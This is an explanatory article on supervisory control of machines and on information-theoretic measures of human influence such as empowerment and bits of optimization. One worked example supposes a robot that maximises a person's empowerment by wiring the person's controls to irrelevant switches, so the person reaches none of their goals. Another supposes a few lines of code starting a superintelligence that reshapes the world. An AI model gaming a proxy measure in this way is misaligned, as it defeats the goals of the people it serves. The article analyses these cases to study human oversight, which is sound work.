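# Supervisory control and delegation: how to measure human influence exercised through a few high-level choices

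## What is supervisory control?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person gives a machine goals, plans and occasional corrections, and the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots work this way when the autopilot flies a route they have entered. So do power station operators, the engineers who drive rovers on Mars and, more recently, programmers who give a job to an AI system and review the result. The term comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people and equipment work together. It is based on an analogy with an office supervisor, who gives staff general directives, leaves them to turn these into detailed actions, and receives summaries of the results.

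A delegate is the machine, AI system or person that carries out what a supervisor has asked for. A high-level choice is a choice of goal, plan, system or rule that leaves the detailed actions to a delegate. Supervisors make few choices, nearly all of them high-level, and each can have large consequences. This makes their influence hard to measure, a difficulty that stems from how supervisory control arose.

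### Steering through a delay

The subject began with remote manipulators, which are mechanical arms that an operator works from a distance. Raymond Goertz built early ones in the 1940s and 1950s so that people could handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. According to *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, Goertz first joined pairs of arms with gears and cables. When the operator moved the "master" arm, the "slave" arm copied the motion. This linkage kept the two arms close together, but electrical coupling later let the operator sit almost anywhere.

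Distance delays what the operator sees, though. Someone steering an arm on the Moon sees each movement about 2.6 seconds after ordering it, because the radio signal has to go there and back. An operator who keeps steering during the delay is correcting errors in an old picture and will overshoot. The workable tactic is to make one small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next. William Ferrell, who studied the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, found that the time a task takes rises in proportion to the number of waits. A job of twenty movements on the Moon therefore includes 52 seconds of waiting, which is tolerable. With a round trip of twenty minutes, a realistic figure for Mars, the same job includes six hours and forty minutes of waiting. Sending the sense of touch back to the operator makes matters worse. Sheridan notes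 in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that continuous force feedback makes the whole system unstable if it reaches the steering hand late.

*Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, a 1967 article by Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, proposed a way to reduce the waiting caused by communication delay. Any controlled movement depends on a repeated loop of sensing where the arm is, comparing that with where it should be, and acting. Under direct control, the loop runs through the operator, so signals cross the delayed channel in both directions on every pass. Ferrell and Sheridan suggested running the loop on a computer at the far end, with its own sensors and motors. The operator would send a goal, and the computer would make the small corrections. The operator would then wait through the delay once per instruction instead of once per movement. Sheridan adds that the scheme is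 also useful when the channel has no delay, since a grasped object can slip faster than a distant person can react.

### The definition and the five roles

The fullest early account of supervisory control is in Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop. In their strict definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (arms, valves, wheels) and the surroundings. Their broader definition also covers a computer that expands a person's command into detailed actions without checking the results as it goes. The person at the console may be unable to tell which kind of system it is, because everything passes through the computer in both cases.

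The definition covers a wide range of cases. Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a simple case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In a more complex case, one supervisor's station may direct many separate controllers, each running its own task. Across these cases, the human's work is more intermittent than continuous and requires more thought than manual skill.

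Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (Sheridan and Hennessy call the second role "instruct.") A job from Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman*, the 1979 publication of Thurston Brooks's master's thesis at MIT, illustrates these roles. The operator of a computer-assisted arm wants to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box.

The operator first plans the job. The nut could be anywhere, but the box always stands in the same place, so the operator splits the job into a part that starts from wherever the arm is and a part with a fixed destination. To teach the machine, the operator moves the arm onto the nut, presses a button to record the position, and adds the steps one at a time: grip, turn half a circle, pull back a little. Next, the operator adds a condition. If the arm meets more than a set amount of resistance as it pulls, the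 nut is still on the thread, so the program lets go and repeats the turn. If the resistance is lower, the nut is free and the program moves on to the box. The operator saves the whole sequence under one button.

Then the program runs and the operator monitors it on a television screen. The computer also monitors the force at each joint, and if the arm hits something, the computer backs it off, beeps and flashes a warning. The operator can intervene by pressing a stop button or by pulling on the manual control, which gives the operator direct control of the arm again. A red panic button cuts the power. The operator learns from the run and applies this to the next plan, for example by setting a better force threshold after a nut has stuck.

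The operator never specifies how many half-turns the nut needs. That number depends on the bolt, and the program determines it by pulling on the nut to test whether it is free. Most of the detail in the arm's motion comes from carrying out a short instruction under particular physical conditions.

The roles also run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the fastest loop is within monitoring, where the supervisor makes small adjustments. A slower loop runs from intervening back to teaching, and the slowest runs from learning back to planning. Monitoring has proved the hardest of the five roles to do well for long, because attention drifts and odd readings come to look normal. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that automation makes this worse, because the more a machine does alone, the less a person can check without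 giving up the benefit of delegating. They conclude that effective supervision shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. The five-role scheme is still in use. For example, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) reworked it in *The Work Behind Delegation* for programmers supervising AI coding agents.

### Levels of automation

The five roles describe what a supervisor does, but not how much the machine decides alone. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The revised scale, paraphrased, is:

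| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
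| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Approving a plan belongs at level 5 and vetoing one at level 6. In both, the person answers yes or no to a proposal from the machine. But if the supervisor doesn't respond, for example because they are asleep, the machine does nothing at level 5 and carries out its plan at level 6.

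Setting a goal is harder to place on the scale, because the scale grades one decision at a time and takes the job as given. Someone who tells a machine to fetch the nut is at level 1 for the goal, having chosen it without help, and at level 7 or above for the hundreds of joint movements that follow. The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addresses this by splitting a system's work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and giving each its own level, so a machine can be highly automatic in execution and barely automatic in deciding. Even so, a level describes only who makes a decision and ignores how much it matters, so approving a plan to move a nut and approving a plan to shut down a reactor both count as level 5.

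### An early test against manual control

Brooks used the nut-removing system, which he named SUPERMAN, to test whether supervision gets work done faster. The hardware was a minicomputer and a master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom. Operators watched the arm on black-and-white television, with one or two camera views. They did six jobs that Brooks had picked to resemble underwater work: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, taking off a nut, sorting thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging simulated soil with a shovel.

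Operators controlled the arm manually in four ways. The crudest was a set of switches, each driving one motion of the arm. Next came a joystick, then a master arm whose movements the slave arm copied, and finally a master arm that also transmitted the forces on the slave arm back to the operator's hand. Operators could instead use a stored program. One button press started the entire job for the tool rack, because its position was already stored in the computer. For a nut or a block, the operator first steered the gripper to the object and then handed control to the computer.

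The seven participants were Brooks, who had more than 200 hours of practice, four others with about 20 hours of training each, and two with three hours. They repeated each test five times. Testing every combination would have taken 1,120 runs, but Brooks needed only 680, partly because he calculated some results instead of measuring them. For the nut and the valve, he added the program's fixed running time to the time an operator had needed to reach the object by hand.

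Supervisory control helped on every task when the alternative was switches or a joystick, most of all in fetching and returning tools. It offered little or no advantage over the master arm with force feedback. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a later paper by Brooks and Sheridan on the same runs, reports that this arm was slightly faster than supervisory control but led to more errors. For sorting blocks and digging, even the master arm without force feedback was faster than supervisory control. Untrained people benefited more from supervisory control than trained people did.

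The samples were small, with three people doing four of the jobs and only one person doing the valve and the digging. The experiment also left out signal delay, the condition that had prompted the idea, because the equipment for simulating it was not ready in time. Brooks argued that this favoured the manual operators, since a delay could only have hurt them. This seems right, because the program ran beside the arm and would have lost little. Starr (1981), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, likewise reported shorter completion times in a preliminary evaluation, and a preference for supervisory over manual control.

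In the block-sorting job, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm then executed that command correctly and carried the block to the wrong bucket. Under manual control, a slip of the hand usually puts the arm only a few centimetres off, and the next movement can correct it, but a mistaken high-level choice is carried through to the end of the job. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that in large systems, an inappropriate action is more likely to lead to a loss of control when a command passes through more levels and has wider effects, unless the lower levels interpret the command sensibly.

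### Driving on Mars

Mars rovers are a clear example of supervisory control because the signal delay rules out continuous control from Earth. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between the planets, depending on their positions in their orbits. Niemeyer and colleagues describe how people therefore define the goal of a movement, and the rover reaches it autonomously using its own sensors.

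The team on Earth that operates NASA's Perseverance rover normally sends it one batch of commands per Martian day. The planners study the latest images and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also mark areas the rover must avoid and list the day's observations and arm movements. The rover then carries out the batch and sends back its results in time for the next round of planning.

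Between waypoints, the navigation software drives the rover by itself. It builds a map of the ground from stereo images, compares possible paths for safety, steers around rocks and uses further images to work out how far the wheels have slipped. A separate program can choose rocks for one of the instruments to examine with a laser. *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars* (Vandi Verma and colleagues, 2023) reported that the navigation software had evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres. The older rover Opportunity did 2.4 kilometres of such driving in its fourteen-year life. By December 2025, according to NASA, Perseverance had driven nearly 40 kilometres, more than 90 per cent of it autonomously.

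That month the division of labour shifted again. A generative AI model chose the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, a job human planners would normally have done. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the resulting commands in simulation before sending them. This moved the choice of route to level 5 on the ten-step scale, where the computer proposes and people approve, but people still decided where on Mars to go and why.

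### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The obvious way to measure the supervisor's contribution is to count the information in it, in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin toss. A roll of a fair eight-sided die carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the face. The first question cuts the eight possibilities to four, the second to two, and the third to one. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

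Options are seldom equally likely. Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads is then hardly news, and it carries only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Tails is a surprise and carries log₂(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per toss.

This average is the entropy of the coin. For any variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

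H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is zero when the result is certain and highest when all the options are equally likely. A supervisor who approves 99 of every 100 plans therefore supplies about 0.08 bits per decision if an observer can't predict which one they will reject. That is less than a tenth of the information from a fair coin toss.

Entropy measures one variable by itself. Influence concerns two, what the person chose and what then happened, and for this we need mutual information: the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. Suppose a friend rolls the eight-sided die behind a screen and calls out "odd" or "even". Before the call there were three bits of uncertainty. Afterwards four faces remain, which is two bits, so the call and the die share one bit of mutual information. In symbols,

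I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) stands for the uncertainty about X that is left, on average, once Y is known.

The same formula applies to unreliable reports. Suppose the friend tosses a fair coin and announces the wrong side one time in ten. Hearing "heads" then leaves us with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, as with the biased coin above, so the announcement conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A friend who announces at random, without looking at the coin, conveys nothing, no matter how many announcements they make.

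If the supervisor's instruction replaces the announcement and the rover's final position replaces the coin, mutual information measures how precisely the position can be predicted from the instruction. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or some third thing affects both. Measures of influence that use it, such as empowerment, are therefore based on what happens when only the agent's actions vary.

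In a hypothetical example, an operator steers a vehicle by hand for an hour with no delay, choosing one of eight directions every second. If all the directions are equally likely and each choice is independent of the last, the total is 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 bits. A supervisor chooses one of eight destinations once and lets the vehicle drive itself there, which comes to three bits. The count is the same whether the destinations lie a metre apart on bare rock or one is the only dried-up riverbed within reach and the other seven are sand traps. The difficulty is how to measure the supervisor's influence when so few bits can determine so much of what follows.

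## How do measures that count bits score a person's influence?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could affect what happens next. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it for simulated agents that have a body and surroundings but no task. Other researchers have since applied it to people.

### Keeping options open

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, and they have to write and adjust a new one for each system and each job. Klyubin and his two co-authors wanted a single function that made no reference to goals and would suit any agent anywhere. They noticed that many things people and animals strive for give them more options. Money lets a person do more things, and high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates. Good players of the board game Othello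 try to have many legal moves available. Even someone who doesn't yet know what they want can sensibly try to keep their options open.

To turn this into a number, Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's message is a sequence of n actions, and what arrives at the other end is the state of the world n steps later, as far as the agent's own sensors can detect it. The mutual information between the two depends partly on how the agent picks its actions, since an agent that always does the same thing sends no message. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of picking them could produce:

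E = max I(A; S),

where A is the sequence of actions, S is the later state, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for A. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. An agent has zero empowerment if it has a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result, and one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two states and tell them apart.

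In a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same result, empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach. The mutual information is H(S) − H(S|A), and the second term is zero because the actions A determine the later state S. The agent maximizes the remaining term, H(S), by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and giving these sequences equal probability. With N reachable states, empowerment is therefore log₂ N.

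Klyubin and his co-authors calculated this for an agent on an endless grid that can stay where it is or move one cell left, right, forward or back. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. After five steps that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. The agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, which would give 11.6 bits if each ended in a different cell, but many end in the same one. Noise lowers the score further. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten provides 0.53 bits per use, the same as the unreliable reports of a coin toss described earlier.

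The score falls when options disappear, as a measure of influence should. When an immovable box was placed on the grid, five-step empowerment beside it fell to 5.86 bits because the agent could reach only 58 cells. In a maze, one-step empowerment is 1 bit in a cell with one exit and 2.32 bits in an open cell. If a predator eats the agent, every action has the same effect and the score is zero. Likewise, if a supervisor's menu shrinks from sixteen plans to two, the supervisor's score drops from 4 bits to 1, and a stop button that isn't connected to anything adds nothing. None of these calculations requires knowing what the agent or the supervisor wants.

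Measuring empowerment is useful when a person's goals are hard to identify. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trying to walk to a goal on a grid, with heavy blocks in the way that only a robot could move. The robot didn't know where the goal was. One version inferred the goal from the person's steps, and another tried to increase the person's empowerment, estimated from the number of distinct end states in 1,000 sampled runs. When blocks trapped the person in the middle of the grid and any square could be the goal, the robot that inferred the goal succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and the robot that increased empowerment succeeded in all of them. The first robot failed when it moved a block onto the goal by mistake, because the person then stood waiting next to the block and gave the robot no further evidence of where the goal was.

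Goal inference did better when the robot considered only two possible goals and one of them was right. It then also succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment robot. Ignoring goals is therefore slower when the goal is easy to guess. In this test, a simple program that always stepped towards the goal played the part of the person, but Du and colleagues also had real people land a simulated spacecraft in another study. A rougher proxy for empowerment, based on how widely the final states varied, raised their success rate.

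### The pilot and the supervisor

Suppose the hand-steered vehicle from the earlier example is a motorboat with an hour to reach one of four ports. The pilot still chooses one of eight headings every second. A supervisor instead chooses a port and leaves the steering to an autopilot, which always takes the same track to a given port.

If every track counts as a separate outcome, the pilot can produce 8³⁶⁰⁰ outcomes, or the 10,800 bits calculated earlier. The supervisor can produce four outcomes, or 2 bits, so the pilot's score is 5,400 times as high.

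If only the port of arrival counts, the pilot can bring about the same four outcomes as the supervisor, and both score 2 bits. The gap has vanished, although neither of them has gained or lost any control over the boat. (Counting "still at sea" as a fifth outcome would raise the pilot's score to 2.32 bits.)

The 2005 definition gives a third answer because it counts only where an agent can end up, regardless of its route. If the chart is divided into small squares and the launch moves one square per second in any of the eight directions, with no land in the way, it can be in any of 7,201 × 7,201 squares after an hour. That is about 52 million squares, which gives the pilot 25.6 bits. The total is far below the 10,800 bits for paths because so many tracks end in the same square. A second hour at sea would double the bits for paths but add only 2 bits for final squares. *Keep Your Options Open*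 (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes this slow growth as typical of grid worlds, where empowerment rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

| What counts as an outcome | Pilot | Supervisor who picks a port |
|---|---|---|
| The whole track | 10,800 bits | 2 bits |
| The square where the launch ends up | 25.6 bits | 2 bits |
| The port of arrival | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If the autopilot accepted any square on the chart as a destination, the supervisor would score 25.6 bits in the middle row for a single instruction, the same as for an hour of steering.

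Researchers measure influence over both paths and end points. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) measure it over the whole path and let the person react to events along the way. In a deterministic world, their measure equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, and it can never exceed the number of steps times the bits in one action. They call it the most generous of the available definitions.

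Even on this generous definition, a sensible pilot uses very little of the 10,800 bits. To use them all, the pilot would have to choose every heading at random, and the launch would wander. A pilot who always takes the best course to the port they want produces one of four tracks in calm water, so the track contains 2 bits of information about the pilot's choice, the same as the supervisor's. Correcting for wind and current adds nothing, because the corrections follow from where the launch is and where it is going. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that someone who pursues one of N goals by a fixed method never needs more than log₂ N bits. Most of the gap between the pilot and the supervisor therefore comes from things the pilot could do but has no reason to.

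Such unused possibilities could mislead a robot that tries to maximise a person's empowerment. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot decides what a person's controls will do for the next three steps. It can connect them to seven switches that are irrelevant to anything the person wants. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in all. Alternatively, the robot can let the person reach any one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 possible paths, or 3.7 bits. The robot would choose the switches, and the person would achieve none of the four goals. This is one reason for measures such as individual power, which count the goals a person could attain.

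The 2005 experiments already showed that empowerment depends on which outcomes count. When the agent on the grid could push the box, its empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When the agent's sensor no longer included the box's position, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

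Later work makes this choice an explicit part of the definition. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula contains a "sensor" that selects which components of the state the agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that the score depends on a time horizon and on how finely we distinguish states. The horizon matters because the measure treats all the states at the end of it as equal. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes two starting points from which an agent can reach the same number of states in three steps. Both have the same three-step empowerment, even though every path from one of them leads to a dead end. Similarly, a port that freezes for the winter an hour after the launch arrives counts as much as one that is ice-free all year.

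So empowerment requires no scale of value, but someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. Counting ports makes sense because people travel to reach ports, which is a fact about their goals. Choosing what to count can be much less contentious than assigning a value to each port, but it still determines whether the pilot's influence is equal to the supervisor's or thousands of times as great.

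### How fast people supply bits

An agent's score can't exceed the information in its actions, whichever outcomes we count. Anthony notes that an agent with four possible actions has at most 2 bits of empowerment per step. The rate at which people can produce distinct actions therefore limits their scores on all of these measures.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put this rate at about 10 bits per second. To calculate it, they had to decide which actions count as different. Measuring a person's movements to the nearest micron instead of the nearest centimetre gives a much larger number of bits, and the movements themselves don't show which precision is correct. They therefore looked only at tasks with a clear standard of success. When someone types from a manuscript, hitting a different key is a different action, but holding the key down for 92 milliseconds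 instead of 91 is noise.

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five characters per word. Because English is so predictable, each keystroke carries only about 1 bit, for a total of about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Other figures come from competitions. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The order of a shuffled pack of cards carries 226 bits, and the fastest memoriser learned it in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising random binary digits over five minutes equals 4.9 bits per second.

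Some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected are higher. The rate for speech is 39 bits per second, though that figure includes much of the redundancy of language. The highest rate, 30 to 50 bits per second, comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw sixteen line drawings for half a second and most people could name two. If each name is a choice from about 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. This rate measures recognition, and nobody acts on the world that fast. Zheng and Meister regard many of their numbers as rough, probably right to within a factor of two.

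Supervisors often work with a mouse, which is slower than typing. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing and clicking at targets delivered 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with a brain-computer interface.

A low bit rate need not limit a person if something else supplies the detail. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person who controls a robotic exoskeleton by voice. If the machine can predict likely requests, the person can get a sip of beer with a few words, without specifying the arm's path. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) similarly argues that much of the complexity of human action can come from the structure of the body, low-level nervous control, feedback from the senses and the surroundings, while the person makes choices slowly.

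### Approvals, menus and written instructions

Approving or rejecting a plan supplies at most 1 bit, as does a vote between two candidates. Choosing from 16 plans supplies at most 4 bits. A supervisor who rules on one plan a minute for an eight-hour day makes 480 decisions and supplies at most 480 bits. If they approve 99 plans in every 100, as in the earlier example, the day's total is about 39 bits.

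Written instructions carry far more information than approvals. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated how much information English text contains by asking people to guess the next character. They guessed right so often that he put the average at only about 1 bit per character. An instruction of 600 characters, or roughly a hundred words, therefore carries about 600 bits. A fast typist can write that much in a minute, and it is more than the supervisor in the last example could supply in a whole day of approvals.

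Language models now allow a more thorough version of Shannon's game. A model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the less probable the actual next piece, the more bits it carries. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the average bits per character fell within Shannon's bounds when the models had seen 100 characters. The average was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, so long texts contain less information per character than short ones.

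Two other estimates give an idea of the margin of error. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a rate equivalent to about 3.7 bits per token, a piece of text three or four characters long. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), without using a language model, reports 0.77 bits per character for long-form English prose stripped of punctuation and digits. These rates imply 460 to 740 bits for our instruction. Someone who knew the writer and the project well could predict more of the instruction, so their estimate would be lower.

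Much of this information never affects the outcome. "Put the nut in the box" and "drop the nut into the box" are different messages with the same result. To account for this, Klyubin and his co-authors grouped together all the action sequences that have the same effect. If a machine can do only sixteen different things, its supervisor has at most 4 bits of influence over what it does, however detailed the instructions are. The 600 bits are an upper limit, which a supervisor approaches only if the delegate responds differently to almost every instruction.

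The number of bits in an instruction doesn't indicate how important it is. A paragraph about the layout of a web page can contain 600 times as much information as a yes or no on whether to shut down a reactor.

### Four hundred gigabits per second

One informal estimate extends the count to all of humanity. It starts from the idea that an agent making one yes-or-no choice per second can at best halve the range of possible futures each second, however intelligent it is. An agent that supplies 50 bits per second can halve the range 50 times. Multiplying this by the number of people alive gives

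50 × 8 billion = 400 billion bits per second,

or 400 gigabits per second, as the most control that humanity could have over the world.

The estimate is meant as an upper bound, and its assumptions are generous. The figure of 50 bits per second is the top of the range for recognising drawings. With the more typical 10 bits per second, the total would be 80 gigabits per second. The calculation also treats humanity as a single rational agent while assuming that everyone's choices are independent. But people imitate each other, follow the same rules and react to the same news, so their actions are partly predictable from one another and contain less information in total.

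It is hard to say whether 400 gigabits per second is a lot, because the total gives the same weight to a bit that decides a comma as to a bit that decides a war. For the same reason, it doesn't help much to know that this rate is enough to pick one possibility every second from a set whose size takes about 120 billion digits to write down, or that it equals the combined speed of 4,000 home internet connections of 100 megabits per second.

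The estimate's author later conceded that the starting idea is not quite right, because a person could press "go" on a machine built to carry out their wishes, and the machine's later actions might have no such limit.

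## Can a delegate add to the bits a person supplies?

When a person's choice affects the world only through a delegate, the outcome can't carry more information about the choice than the delegate received, however capable the delegate is. This is the best argument for scoring supervisors in bits. Apparent counterexamples, such as the "go" button, mostly depend on which inputs we count and what we compare them with.

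### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a supervisor wants a boat to go to one of four ports and sends an instruction to the autopilot. Let X be the port the supervisor wants, Y the instruction, and Z the place where the boat ends up. The autopilot knows nothing about X except what it receives in Y. The data-processing inequality then limits how much Z can reveal about X:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) gives a short proof. There are two ways to split up the information that Y and Z together carry about X, and they must give the same total:

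I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. Here it is zero, because the instruction was the autopilot's only source of information about X. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). I(X;Y) is in turn at most the entropy of the instruction, which is at most 2 bits for a choice among four ports.

Errors reduce the information further. If a supervisor chooses between two ports and an assistant passes on the wrong one a tenth of the time, 0.53 bits get through, as with the unreliable coin reports. If the assistant's message goes to a helmsman who also mishears a tenth of the time, the boat goes to the wrong port 18 per cent of the time and only 0.32 bits remain. A delegate further down the chain can't restore information that an earlier one has lost.

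The limit applies only to information about the supervisor's choice. In rough water, the boat's track may contain thousands more bits about wind and waves.

The inequality also assumes that the delegate has no other source of information about X. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) makes this condition exact by proving that data-processing inequalities hold if and only if a system evolves without an external memory. A delegate that keeps notes on the person it works for doesn't meet this condition.

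### Optimization at a distance

A theorem from 2022 applies the same idea to how far a person shifts the world from what would otherwise have happened. This requires a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities that actions or outcomes would have had by default. The "bits of optimization" are the divergence between the actual distribution P and the reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

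For example, suppose a boat with nobody in charge is equally likely to drift into any of 16 coves. A supervisor's instruction confines it to four of them, each still equally likely. The probability of each of those four rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a ratio of 4, so the supervisor has applied log₂ 4 = 2 bits of optimization.

According to the theorem, this number can't grow as effects spread from the person to the delegate and on to the rest of the world. Let A be the person's instruction and B what the delegate does. The person may depart from the reference distribution, but the delegate must respond to any given instruction in the same way in both cases. Writing D(A) for the divergence between the actual and reference distributions of A, and so on, we can break down the divergence for A and B together in two ways:

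D(A,B) = D(A) + D(B|A)

D(A,B) = D(B) + D(A|B).

In the first line, D(B|A) is zero because the delegate's responses are the same in both cases. In the second, D(A|B) can't be negative, so D(B) ≤ D(A). The same argument applies to the step from the delegate's actions to their effects, and to every later step.

Suppose the supervisor would by default name each of four ports equally often but instead always names the same one. The instruction then has 2 bits of optimization. If the autopilot reaches the named port nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the port reached has only 1.37 bits.

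The mathematics predates its use here, and textbooks on information theory derive it as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. When the same process acts on two different starting distributions, the difference between them tends to fade and never grows. The proof also requires each stage to depend on the person only through the stage before it. A delegate that watches its results and adjusts meets this condition if we treat each moment as a separate stage, but one that learns about the supervisor by some other means does not.

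### Pressing "go"

The 400-gigabit estimate's author qualified it because of a "go" button, which supplies at most 1 bit. Yet a capable machine with a standing order to serve whoever presses the button might then spend years arranging the world in great detail to suit them.

Suppose the person might have any of 1,024 wishes, all equally likely, so the wish contains 10 bits. If the machine's only contact with the person is the button, and the person would press it whatever they wanted, the machine has to guess, and the outcome carries no information about the wish. If the machine also reads the person's letters, which narrow the wish to 32 candidates, and picks one of these at random, the outcome carries 5 bits about the wish. If the machine can question the person until only one candidate remains, the outcome carries all 10 bits, although the button press is the same in all three cases.

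The button example is therefore consistent with the data-processing inequality, provided that Y includes everything the machine receives about the person. But it shows that counting only deliberate commands can miss information the person supplies. The robot that Du and colleagues programmed also used this second route, inferring a person's goal from their steps without being told where the goal was.

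It is less clear whether the extra bits belong in a measure of the person's influence. Answers to the machine's questions surely do, because they are instructions given in stages. Letters the person wrote years earlier are a harder case. When the machine uses them, the outcome depends on what the person wants, but the person wasn't choosing an outcome when they wrote them and may not know that the machine has read them. The letters should count in a measure of how well the world matches people's wishes, but perhaps most of them should be left out of a measure of what people can bring about on purpose.

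The second route also has a ceiling if the machine learns only from what people do. At 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours a day, a person produces about 210 million bits a year. That is far more than one press of a button, but much of it would be irrelevant to the wish. General knowledge about people adds nothing to the total. For example, nearly everyone wants to avoid being burnt, so a machine can serve a person well by preventing burns without having learned anything about that person in particular.

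### A few lines of code

In another proposed counterexample, someone sends a few lines of code, say 300 bits, to a distant server. The code starts a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, which then optimizes every part of the world. The chance of the resulting world arising at random seems far smaller than the chance of 300 random bits matching the code, so more optimization seems to have come out than went in.

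But the theorem compares two cases that differ only in the sender, so the server works the same way in both. If the reference distribution is a message of 300 random bits, the message is the right code with probability 1 in 2³⁰⁰, and the system then responds as it would if someone had chosen the code deliberately. The transformed world therefore had a default probability of at least 1 in 2³⁰⁰, and reaching it counts as at most 300 bits.

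The theorem's author replied that the sender still can't choose the system's target without supplying more bits. Without them, the sender can only start the system towards a target it was already likely to pursue. If every working version of the code leads to the same future, the sender can choose only whether to run the code.

This reply is correct, but the extra bits may be easy to supply. Picking one of a million targets takes about 20 bits, roughly the information in 20 characters of English. Describing a detailed future that the system couldn't work out for itself would take far more. A short message might therefore give its sender enormous power, as long as somebody had already built a system that could interpret it.

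That earlier work matters when we divide the credit. Suppose a button either opens a thousand doors or closes them all. Independent doors would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but the button offers only two, so choosing between them supplies 1 bit. Whoever wired the doors together supplied the other 999 bits by ruling out the remaining arrangements.

### What computation adds

Capable delegates clearly contribute something. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level without records of human play. It had only the rules of each game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. By standard measures of information, it therefore seems to have learned almost nothing, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues reject.

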